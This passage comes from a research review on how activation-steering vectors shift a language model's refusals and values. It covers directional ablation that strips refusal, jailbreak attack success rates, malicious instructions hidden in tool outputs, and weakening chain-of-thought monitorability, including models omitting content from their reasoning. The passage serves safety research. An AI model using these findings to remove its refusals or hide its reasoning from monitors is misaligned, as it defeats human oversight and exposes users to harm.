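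*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the setting in which a model is deployed shifts its decisions more often than rephrasing the question does. A change of setting produced a statistically significant shift in 37% of the tests of individual decisions, compared with 10% for rephrasing. Together with the persona results, this makes it doubtful that a model has a single ranking of outcomes that holds in every setting.

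Values can still drift even if they vary by setting. A person may be more generous at home than at work, and still become less generous in both. An edit can change a model's whole pattern of choices across settings, so a developer has to compare the edited and unedited models within each one. If a mathematics vector made a model keep more of the $100 across wordings and deployments, and had a larger effect than random vectors of the same length, it would be hard to describe that as a change in competence alone.

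## Whether written reasoning corrects or amplifies the change

Most studies of side effects use models that answer immediately. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and each sentence becomes input for the next. If a vector pushes the model towards a bad conclusion, the model may contradict that conclusion later in its reasoning. But it may also build on the first bad sentence, so a slight push at the start could lead to a completely different answer.

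### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

A chat model without written reasoning has to choose between refusing and complying by the time it writes the first words of its reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point where four open reasoning models make this choice. Two learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, and a third, Qwen3 8B, learned from a larger Qwen model. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, by reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about written safety rules.

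For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, the researchers sampled five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If one chain always led to a score of 0 and another always led to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain. If the outcome were already settled before the reasoning began, fixing the chain would not reduce the standard deviation in this way. In all four models, fixing the chain reduced it substantially. In GPT-OSS it fell to 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

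The researchers tested which part of the chain mattered, using 32 requests per model for which different chains led to different outcomes. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. In the Llama model distilled from R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the Qwen model, which was also distilled from R1. In GPT-OSS, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

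In a model like the distilled Llama, a mathematics vector that changes how the chain opens could therefore be enough to reverse a refusal.

### How early the outcome settles

The 32 requests are unusual because the researchers chose ones where the chain made a difference. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied thousands of harmful and harmless requests without selecting them this way. They trained a probe on the hidden state of the chain's first token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy was between 76% and 88% in four models, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe given only the first word, without the hidden state, did little better than guessing.

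They also cut chains after 20% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, they measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was already below 0.2. That could mean that about 19 in 20 answers agree after every cut. It could also mean that four fifths of the cuts lead to a settled outcome and the rest are close to a coin flip. The second possibility would reconcile the two studies: most requests are easy enough to settle early, while the chain decides the borderline ones. An audit of value drift would need to include those borderline cases.

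Ri and colleagues also found that the text of 15% to 34% of chains swung at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most swings (71% to 92%) had no statistically detectable effect on the answer, and about three quarters came when the outcome was already nearly certain. A chain that seems to weigh a request carefully is therefore poor evidence that the model could still have answered differently. But the swings that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real correction does occur.

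Switching thinking on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where the outcome changed, three models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, which fits the earlier evidence on reasoning-induced misalignment, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more. No model got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

None of this involved editing hidden states, so it is only indirect evidence about steering. If the hidden state at the start of the written reasoning predicts the outcome, a steering vector applied to the prompt could change that outcome before the model starts writing, and later reasoning would seldom reverse the change.

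Interventions in the text also work best early. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) inserted a short safety reminder whenever a separate model judged a reasoning step unsafe. In models that handle images as well as text, doing this in the first one to three steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the response safe. In one model, harmful compliance under attack fell from 69% to 6%. They also report almost no loss on a test of visual mathematics, but that test doesn't measure needless refusals. Ri and colleagues tried three methods of inserting safety text into the reasoning of Olmo 3 7B. Harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to between 30.7% and 38.0%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to between 43.5% and 49.1%. The inserted text seems to have made that model more cautious in general, not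 better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What removing refusal costs a reasoning model

Yamaguchi and colleagues also applied directional ablation to their four reasoning models, at every layer and token. The table shows the share of 487 requests that each model refused. The last column gives the average compliance score on 24 requests that all four models had reliably refused.

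| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Compliance score on the 24 requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 93.4% | 3.5% | 0.52 |

Written reasoning did not restore the lost refusals, even in GPT-OSS, which was trained to recall safety rules while reasoning. The reasoning may have limited the loss of refusals on the 24 requests, where two of the models got only about halfway to full compliance.

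Competence fell much more than Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. On competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning puzzles, scores typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, and ten of the twelve results got worse. A 20% loss, for example, would take a score from 60% to 48%.

One possible explanation is that refusal and reasoning overlap more in these models. Another is that errors add up over a long solution. Suppose the edit gives each step an extra 1% chance of going wrong. An answer that takes one step loses 1%, but a solution with 30 steps succeeds only

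0.99³⁰ = 74%

as often as before, a loss of 26%. If the model caught half of its new errors, the loss would still be 14%. The same slight disturbance could then look harmless on a multiple-choice test and serious on competition mathematics. Raj's results for written mathematics in ordinary chat models point the same way.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also screened their edit less strictly for side effects than Arditi and colleagues did. They chose the layer that removed refusal best while keeping most responses coherent and complete, which may explain some of the extra side effects. On the 24 requests, all four models also failed more often to finish their reasoning after the edit, and GPT-OSS sometimes got stuck in a loop, so written reasoning can amplify a disturbance.

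### Reasoning written before the edit

In that experiment, the edited model also wrote the chain of thought. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated steering's effect on the chain from its effect on the answer. They steered the R1-distilled Llama model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. Steering removed well under half of the refusals when they kept the chain the model had written without steering, most of them when the model had no chain, and nearly all of them when it wrote a new chain under steering.

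An unedited chain of reasoning therefore seems to reduce the edit's effect, while a chain written under the edit increases it. The first finding is less certain because the comparison has no run without both the reasoning and the edit. A model trained always to reason first may refuse less often when it is prevented from reasoning, even without the edit, and that would account for part of the difference.

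When the researchers switched the steering off but left the rewritten reasoning in place, the model still complied with about half of the requests. Berg and Kaiser showed that stored hidden states can carry an effect too, so a developer who switches a vector off halfway through a task has to discard both those states and the text the model wrote while the vector was on.

A developer who adds a reasoning vector usually wants to change the written reasoning, so the model writes it under the edit and lacks the protection that unedited reasoning would provide. Applying the vector later, as Cheng and colleagues did with confidence steering, might help, because the model has probably made most decisions about refusal by then. But the refusal cliff described earlier shows that some models can still lose the refusal signal at the very end of their reasoning.

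### A test with thinking on and off

Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, ran the same intervention with and without written reasoning. They trained steering vectors that raise or lower a model's willingness to rely on claims it can't check, such as a user's statement that a backup has finished. They then tested the vectors on AgentHarm, which gives a tool-using model harmful tasks and matched benign ones. They applied the vectors to the user's messages and the tools' outputs, but not to the model's own reasoning.

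Without thinking, steering Qwen3.5 9B from strong distrust to strong trust raised its score on harmful tasks from 16.3% to 34.5%. With thinking on, the harmful score still rose with trust and refusals still fell. The benign tasks gave a different result:

| | Benign score, unsteered | Benign score, strong distrust | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 68.6% | 54.0% | 14.6 |
| Thinking on | 73.7% | 68.7% | 5.0 |

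Thinking prevented about two thirds of the loss. Each score without thinking has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the 9.6-point difference between the losses is probably real but could be much smaller. The comparison covers only one model and one benchmark.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that reasoning limits the damage to capability. But a benign score on AgentHarm doesn't measure competence alone, because an agent that distrusts its user may decline a legitimate instruction it could have carried out. Outright refusals explain only about 4 of the 14.6 points, but an agent can also hold back by doing part of a task or asking for confirmation. If that happened here, reasoning partly corrected excess caution, which is closer to a value than a skill. It did not correct excess trust in the same way, since more trust still led to more harmful actions.

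### Two ways to read the evidence

Written reasoning may protect competence better than values. A plausible reason is that a wrong intermediate result tends to conflict with something else in the problem, so a model that checks its work has a chance of finding it. But if an edit makes a model give harm less weight, its conclusion may not conflict with anything in the problem, and rechecking the argument will give the same result. Written safety rules could give the model something to check against, but GPT-OSS had learned such rules and still lost nearly all its refusals.

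The alternative is that the experiments differ mainly in which tokens the researchers edited.

| Experiment | Was the reasoning edited? | Refusal or safety | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Yes | Refusals mostly lost | Reasoning scores down 5% to 30% |
| *Beyond a Single Direction*, original chain | No | Most refusals kept | Not reported |
| *Beyond a Single Direction*, new chain | Yes | Refusals nearly all lost | Not reported |
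| Lasnier and colleagues, thinking on | Only indirectly, through the messages and tool outputs | Effect persisted | Benign score down 5 points |

Competence suffered most where the edit acted on the reasoning itself, as one would expect if disturbed reasoning is less useful for catching errors. The choice of tokens also mattered in another experiment by Lasnier and colleagues, who hid malicious instructions in tool outputs. Without steering, Qwen3.5 9B followed these instructions 14.3% of the time. Steering towards distrust cut this to 1.1% when applied to both the user's messages and the tool outputs, but raised it to 21.2% when applied only to the user's messages, perhaps because this made the model rely more on its tools.

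Which tokens were steered explains more of the disagreement between the studies. It can't explain the contrast within the thinking test, which steered the same tokens with thinking on and off, so reasoning may still protect some behaviours more than others. The evidence for this is a single comparison, and the protected behaviour may not have been competence. A better test would apply one reasoning vector to only the prompt, only the reasoning chain and only the answer, each with thinking on and off, and measure both mathematics and choices that don't depend on skill. If reasoning mainly protects competence, the mathematics scores should recover with thinking on while the choices stay shifted, whichever tokens are steered.

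### When the reasoning is no longer visible

A chain of thought may help a developer notice value drift even if it doesn't correct the drift. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that unsteered chains tended to include ethical reasons that the steered ones lacked, although the researchers did not check this across all their examples. Comparing chains written with and without a steering vector is an easy way to look for drift, as long as the model writes down the considerations that affect its decision.

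Recent models do this less reliably. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still find this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.

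Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without a chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, found that this ability improves as models get better at the basic task of predicting text, and that some changes in architecture also improve it.

This weakens the safeguard sooner for values than for competence. A long proof or a large programming task may still need written steps, so a reader can find where an edited model went wrong. Deciding whether to refuse a request, slightly distort the truth or favour one person over another takes far less than 40 minutes of thought. Ri and colleagues studied models with 20 billion weights or fewer and could usually predict refusal before the first word of reasoning. A frontier model could make such a decision entirely in its hidden states, where a steering vector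 acts, so the vector could change the decision while the chain of thought reads the same as before.

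## Whether side effects can be predicted before the intervention

Written reasoning may not reveal value drift, so a developer would like to know in advance what a vector is likely to disturb. Testing takes time and only detects changes in behaviours that someone thought to test. But if competence and values systematically depend on the same mechanisms, a quick measurement on the unedited model should give some warning of side effects.

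The candidate predictor that takes the least compute is the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction, on the assumption that only a vector pointing away from the refusal direction will weaken refusal. Two studies from 2026 tested this heuristic and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### A near-perfect correlation

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, survival instinct, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, in six models. For each vector, the researchers measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and calculated how fast it rose:

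slope = (rate at 1.5 − rate at −1.5) / 3

They then correlated the slopes with the vectors' cosine similarities to a refusal direction, which they found using Arditi and colleagues' method. If the heuristic works, the correlation should be negative. They repeated the test with two simple attacks.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.82 | 0.15 | −0.94 |
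| Llama 2 7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 |

The one exception was the smallest model under prefix injection. Steering changed its attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, so there was little to predict.

A trait's meaning predicted side effects much less reliably than the cosine did. Steering the Qwen models towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones, while steering them towards self-awareness made them comply more. The sign of the cosine correctly predicted the direction of both changes.

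Zhu and colleagues found a cosine of about −0.13 between reasoning and safety in a model the size of Qwen2.5 7B. On the fitted lines for Qwen2.5 7B, that cosine corresponds to a rise of about 16 points per unit of strength under prefix injection and 3.5 points on plain requests. This is only a rough guide, because they whitened the hidden states first and used different vectors.

However, each correlation rests on only nine vectors, which fall into two groups by cosine, one pointing towards refusal and one away from it. Two well-separated groups can produce a high correlation even if the cosine doesn't predict the order within each group. The cosine also doesn't measure a vector's length. The researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction because the fitted line gets steeper with model size, but longer vectors in the larger models could also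 make the line steeper.

### A matrix of side effects

Ong and colleagues set out to measure side effects in general, not just on refusal. They listed 67 behaviours, including using analogies, making small code changes, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests, and studied them in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and took the difference in means. They kept a vector only if adding it reliably changed the intended behaviour, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still measured the behaviours without a vector, since those could show side effects.

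For each vector, they then found the widest range of strengths at which the model still produced readable text. At five strengths within that range, the model answered 96 prompts four times each, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. If α is the strength and s the score, the slope is

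b = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose a vector for thoroughness has strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for empathy are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is then 0.1, and the score changes by 0.4 across the whole range. The average slope over the 96 prompts fills one cell of a matrix, with the steered behaviour as the row and the measured behaviour as the column.

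To test whether each cell's average slope differed from zero, the researchers divided it by its standard error, which depends on how much the slopes vary between prompts. They tested 3,432 cells in each Gemma model. At the usual 5% level, about 170 of these would look significant by chance even if steering had no side effects. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the cut-off so that no more than about 5% of the flagged effects should be false positives.

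A typical vector had 22 to 33 side effects, which corresponds to the 33% to 50% of cells that passed. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. The figure of about 0.007 points for random directions comes from a small control with one random seed.

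The matrix is fairly reproducible. When the researchers split the prompts in half and built it separately from each half, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86. It's less clear that the scores measure what a person would assume they measure. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement met the study's standard for only four, including detection of harmful intent.

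### Elaborate and terse answers

In all three models, a single dimension accounts for about 64% of the variance in the side-effect matrix. At one end, the model takes initiative, gives examples and builds explanations up in stages. At the other, it gives short, minimal answers. Many vectors push the model toward one end or the other, whatever their intended purpose.

The pattern remained dominant after the researchers corrected the scores for length, so length alone doesn't explain it. Overlap between the judge's definitions alone doesn't explain it either, because the largest pattern in answers written without steering accounts for only 9% to 10% of the variance.

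For values, the pattern accounted for about 41% to 43% of the squared effect size in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen, among the significant effects on four core safety behaviours. A vector that makes a Qwen model write out more steps might therefore change its safety scores because it makes the model more expansive, even if reasoning and safety have no specific link.

The 67 behaviours don't include accuracy on tasks with right answers, so the matrix can't show how competence and values change together. They do include habits close to those that reasoning vectors target, such as checking one's own work, and a vector for that habit passed the test in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B. Ong and colleagues have released the matrices, so a developer can look up how that vector affected refusal.

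### Why a symmetric measure falls short

In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer also covers what isn't known, while a model focused on its own uncertainty stops early.

The cosine between the thoroughness vector and the uncertainty vector cannot predict both effects, because it is the same whichever vector comes first, while the effects have opposite signs. The heuristic predicts that each behaviour strengthens the other if the cosine is positive and weakens the other if it is negative, so it gets the sign of one effect wrong in either case.

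Such conflicts occurred in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, and they held up well when the researchers retested them on separate halves of the prompts. A symmetric measure predicts the same sign for both effects in a pair, so it must get one of them wrong whenever they conflict. Even so, a perfect symmetric measure could get the sign right for 87% to 91% of the effects. Asymmetry therefore can't be the main reason that the cosine predicts so badly. Across the whole matrix, the ordinary cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in held-out behaviours, and the best of five variants explained 23%.

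The cosine was even less useful for predicting refusal. A positive correlation would support the heuristic here, because the outcome is how strictly the model refuses rather than how often an attack succeeds. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were between 0.06 and 0.19, so a weak positive relationship is possible, but not one strong enough to screen vectors.

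*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes using the overlaps between value directions to identify, before deployment, which values will interfere with each other. Its directions overlap by 0.7 to 0.85, so steering along one also moves the hidden state far along the others. But the overlap between two directions is the same whichever one is steered, so it would give the wrong sign for one of the two effects in any pair where the effects have opposite signs. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) instead adds up the expected change along a model's feature directions, weighted by how its hidden states normally vary. This gives the total disturbance, but doesn't predict which behaviour will change or in which direction.

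*Look Before You Steer* (2026) used geometry to predict how easily a feature can be steered, with rank correlations of about 0.4 in magnitude. It leaves side effects to future work, and easily steered features are not necessarily safe to steer.

### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

Ong and colleagues propose a method for forecasting side effects that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It requires the steering vector and 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers, depending on the model, but no steered ones.

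The forecast has two parts. One is a propagation map W, a table of numbers that predicts the hidden state a few layers later from the hidden state where the vector enters. The other is a probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from that later hidden state. For a vector v that steers behaviour A, the forecast effect on behaviour B is

effect of A on B = (W v_A) · r_B

Suppose each later hidden state has only two numbers. The map turns the thoroughness vector into (2, 1) and the uncertainty vector into (−1, 2). The probe for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the probe for disclosing uncertainty is (0, 1).

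| Steered behaviour | Forecast for thoroughness | Forecast for disclosing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 2 | 1 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | −1 | 2 |

The forecast correctly predicts the conflicting signs. A similarity check at that layer would have predicted no effect in either direction, because the cosine between the two mapped vectors is 0.

To test the method, the researchers held out each behaviour in turn and used the forecast to flag the 10% of side effects it rated largest. The forecast got the sign right for 68% to 78% of these, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For flagged effects that were actually among the largest tenth, it got the sign right at least 90% of the time. But the forecast flagged only 18% to 23% of the effects in that largest tenth, so a developer who relied on it would miss most of them.

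The forecast also predicted the size of side effects poorly. Some behaviours change a lot whatever the developer steers, and ranking behaviours by their average change identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. However, that ranking requires measurements from other vectors, which a developer may not have.

Most of the error comes from the probes, since replacing the map's predicted hidden states with those of a model that was actually steered barely reduced it. The probes were trained on ordinary text, and a steered model's hidden states may be unlike any that such text produces. The same weakness could affect probes that monitor a model for harm or dishonesty while a steering vector is active.

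The forecast beats the cosine by less than it beats guessing. When each method flagged its own top tenth, the cosine got the sign right for 66% to 75% of the effects it flagged, and the difference between the methods was within the margin of error in every model. The forecast was better at ranking each vector's side effects, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. It also covers behaviours that have no working vector, for which nobody can compute a cosine.

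A developer who already has a matrix can do better by finding the vector in it with the highest cosine similarity to the new one and using that vector's side effects as the prediction. For new vectors, this gave rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.52. Cosine similarity is therefore useful for finding vectors that do similar things, even though it is a poor predictor of how one vector affects the behaviour that another targets.

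### How strength changes the trade-off

These forecasts give little guidance on how strongly to steer. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) model how the intended effect and the model's general usefulness change as steering strength increases. They call the intended effect "preference", by which they mean the model's tendency to write text that shows a target concept instead of its opposite, such as a favourable restaurant review instead of an unfavourable one. They call general usefulness "utility", which here means the model's tendency to write a sensible review at all.

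To measure them, they take a matched pair of answers, one with the concept (A₊) and one with its opposite (A₋), and calculate the probability that the model writes each:

preference = log P(A₊) − log P(A₋)

utility = log of [P(A₊) + P(A₋)] / [1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋)]

A strong push can take the hidden state outside the region that the model learned to handle in training. Xu and colleagues represent this with a factor D that shrinks as the strength m moves away from some value m₀:

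D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

L and p control how quickly usefulness declines. The full model is then

preference = (αm + β) × D(m) + b

utility = β′ × D(m) + b′

where α measures how well the vector lines up with the concept, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Suppose that L = 25, p = 1, α = 1 and β′ = 4, and that the remaining constants are 0.

| Strength m | D | Preference | Utility |
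|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

At first, preference rises almost in proportion to steering strength, with little loss of utility. Beyond a strength of 5, both preference and utility fall.

For steering vectors in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the curves explained 93% to 99% of the variation. The preference curve has up to nine adjustable constants and the data form a smooth line, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than these figures suggest. The model also assumes that the vector is perpendicular to whatever makes an answer useful, so usefulness can only fall through D. That assumption can't hold for a vector meant to improve reasoning, which is supposed to change competence directly. The model is therefore better at describing the damage from steering too strongly than at predicting a specific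 side effect on values.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves, for a simplified language model, that the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as steering strength increases. It also checks the theory's predictions on eleven real models. Words unrelated to the target peak at a lower strength than target words do, so some side effects may be greater under mild steering than under strong steering. This is a reason to test several strengths, and a straight line fitted across the whole range could miss such effects.

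Garbled text can also hide a side effect. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Falcon3 7B's compliance with one harmful request peaked at 3%, when the random vectors were 0.75 times as long as a typical hidden state. Longer vectors made the answers nonsensical, and the judge counted those answers as safe. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance reached 18% when the vectors were twice as long as a typical hidden state.

### What might reconcile the two cosine findings

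Differences between models can't explain the disagreement, because both studies include Qwen2.5 7B. The table compares how they used it. I reversed the sign of the first correlation so that a positive number supports the heuristic in both columns.

| | *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors compared | 9, from answers to multiple-choice questions | 46, from prompts expressing or suppressing a behaviour |
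| Steered layer | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless requests, selected for its control over refusal | Strict minus lenient refusal |
| Outcome | Share of harmful requests fulfilled | Judged strictness, averaged over mostly harmless prompts |
| Correlation | 0.92 to 0.96 | −0.11 |

The choice of outcome measure probably matters a lot. Averaging over all 96 prompts could hide a loss of refusal here, just as it could with random vectors. The study could not reliably detect even a half-point fall on every borderline request. The judge also counts heavy caveats as strictness. In Qwen, the strictness score is closely tied to the elaborate–terse pattern, so a vector that makes answers longer and more qualified could raise the score without making the model less willing to help with something harmful.

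The choice of vectors may also matter. Several of the nine trait vectors point strongly towards or away from refusal, whereas a vector for using analogies may hardly overlap with it. A narrower spread of cosines weakens any correlation, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the cosines varied only a fifth as much, with the same slope and scatter, a correlation of 0.92 would fall to about 0.43, which is still well above 0.19, the upper end of the interval Ong and colleagues found for Qwen.

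The two studies also measure different cosines, because they use different refusal directions and steer at different depths. *ORBIT* (2026) found that vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly perpendicular in one layer and point in strongly opposed directions in another. A refusal direction is also more likely to predict behaviour if it was selected because removing it changes the model's behaviour than if it only reflects how two sets of prompts differ.

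Even with a good refusal direction, a cosine near 0 doesn't show that an intervention will leave refusal intact. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that removing one refusal direction can change how strongly a perpendicular one appears in later layers. This fits the finding in *The Rogue Scalpel* that features with almost no overlap with refusal could still weaken it. It is probably best to treat a large negative cosine at the steered layer as a real warning, and a small one as very weak evidence either way.

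Researchers could test this in Qwen2.5 7B by steering with both sets of vectors at both layers and scoring the answers both ways. If the correlation is high for all the vectors when the outcome is how many harmful requests the model fulfills, then averaging over harmless prompts had obscured it. If the correlation is high only for the original nine, the heuristic works for traits that already lie close to refusal, and a developer would have little reason to trust it for a mathematics vector.

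## Whether the side effects can be removed

A developer who finds that a steering vector weakens refusal can try to repair the vector. If the repaired vector keeps its benefit and no longer damages safety, the damage came from how the developer built the original vector, and this kind of model can be steered without it.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* proposed subtracting the part of the steering vector that lies along a known refusal direction, but this only partly restored safety. Aravindan and colleagues had the same problem with their corrigibility vector.

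### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use training to find a better direction to remove. They call the method constrained ablation for safe steering, or CAST. (Conditional activation steering, an older and unrelated method, has the same acronym.) If v is the steering vector and r is a direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

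v* = v − (r·v)r

stretched back to the original length of v. Training changes only r and leaves the model's weights alone.

The main aim is to minimize lost refusal. For harmful requests, the method compares the unsteered model with the steered one over the first four tokens of the reply, looking only at words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot":

D = sum over refusal words of p × log(p / q)

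Here p is a word's probability without steering and q is its probability with the corrected vector. If there is only one such word, D is 0.55 when its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and −0.09 when it rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The method therefore also rewards making the model refuse more than it did without steering.

Two limits keep this in check. L_effect measures how much the corrected vector's output differs from the original vector's on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour. L_false measures any increase in refusal words on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each has a tolerance, ε, and the tolerance for false refusals is zero. The Lagrangian combines the aim and the limits in one expression:

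minimize over r, maximize over λ_e and λ_f ≥ 0:

L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_false − ε_f)

The two λs are penalty weights for exceeding the limits. After each training step, λ_e becomes max(0, λ_e + η(L_effect − ε_e)), where η sets how fast the weight changes, and λ_f follows the same rule. If the intended effect has changed more than ε_e allows, λ_e rises and the next steps put more emphasis on preserving the effect. If it has changed less, λ_e falls and training concentrates on refusal again.

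Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which targets reasoning. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six attacks). Three of the attacks were not used in training.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
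| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid 13% to 45% of the damage. Constrained ablation undid 93% of it in Llama and more than 100% in the Qwen models. For the worst combination of trait and attack in Llama, constrained ablation lowered the figure from 51.2% to 8.3%, while removing the refusal direction left it at 51.4%.

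The corrected vectors mostly preserved the intended behaviour. By a judge model's ratings, they kept 105% of the original effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5 14B, though only about 75% in the 14B model when added rather than subtracted. A tighter tolerance helped the 14B model's power-seeking vector, which then kept 93% of its effect and still brought attack success below the unsteered rate.

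Both limits were necessary. Li and Kasneci removed each limit in turn for Llama's corrigibility vector, which originally raised the behaviour score by 1.68 on a ten-point scale. All changes are relative to the unsteered model.

| Limits in force | Attack success, points | Behaviour score | False refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Effect only | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
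| False refusals only | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without any limits, the method turned a corrigibility vector into one that makes the model refuse about half of the borderline harmless requests.

The test closest to a reasoning edit used a vector that makes answers concise, since some reasoning edits also shorten a model's output. In Qwen2.5 7B, this vector raised the average attack success rate by 8.0 points. After correction, the rate was 12.3 points below that of the unsteered model, and the answers stayed just as short.

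### What the correction does to the vector

Li and Kasneci's results support a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that a steering vector contains a separable part that damages safety. Their method restores the vector's length after removing r, so it can produce any vector of that length that lies less than 90° from the original.

Suppose the first coordinate of a toy vector affects refusal and the second affects the intended trait, and v = (−1, 3). Removing the refusal direction and restoring the length gives (0, 3.16). Removing r = (0.96, −0.28) instead, and again restoring the length, gives (0.89, 3.04). The trait is about as strong as before, but the vector now strengthens refusal instead of weakening it. The experiments therefore show that a better vector exists fairly near the original, but not that the original consisted of one part that produced the intended trait and another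 that produced the side effects.

Li and Kasneci's test of how many directions to remove has a similar problem. They removed one, two, four or eight and got the best overall result with one, but this doesn't show how many dimensions refusal has. Removing any set of directions from a single vector subtracts one fixed vector from it, and removing one well-chosen direction can subtract the same vector. The versions must therefore have differed in how well training searched for directions to remove.

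The learned directions differ between traits, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5 7B and removed the average from a new vector for sycophancy. This reduced the rise in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction trained for the sycophancy vector lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. A developer would therefore have to train a new direction for each vector, which takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre chip for a model of this size.

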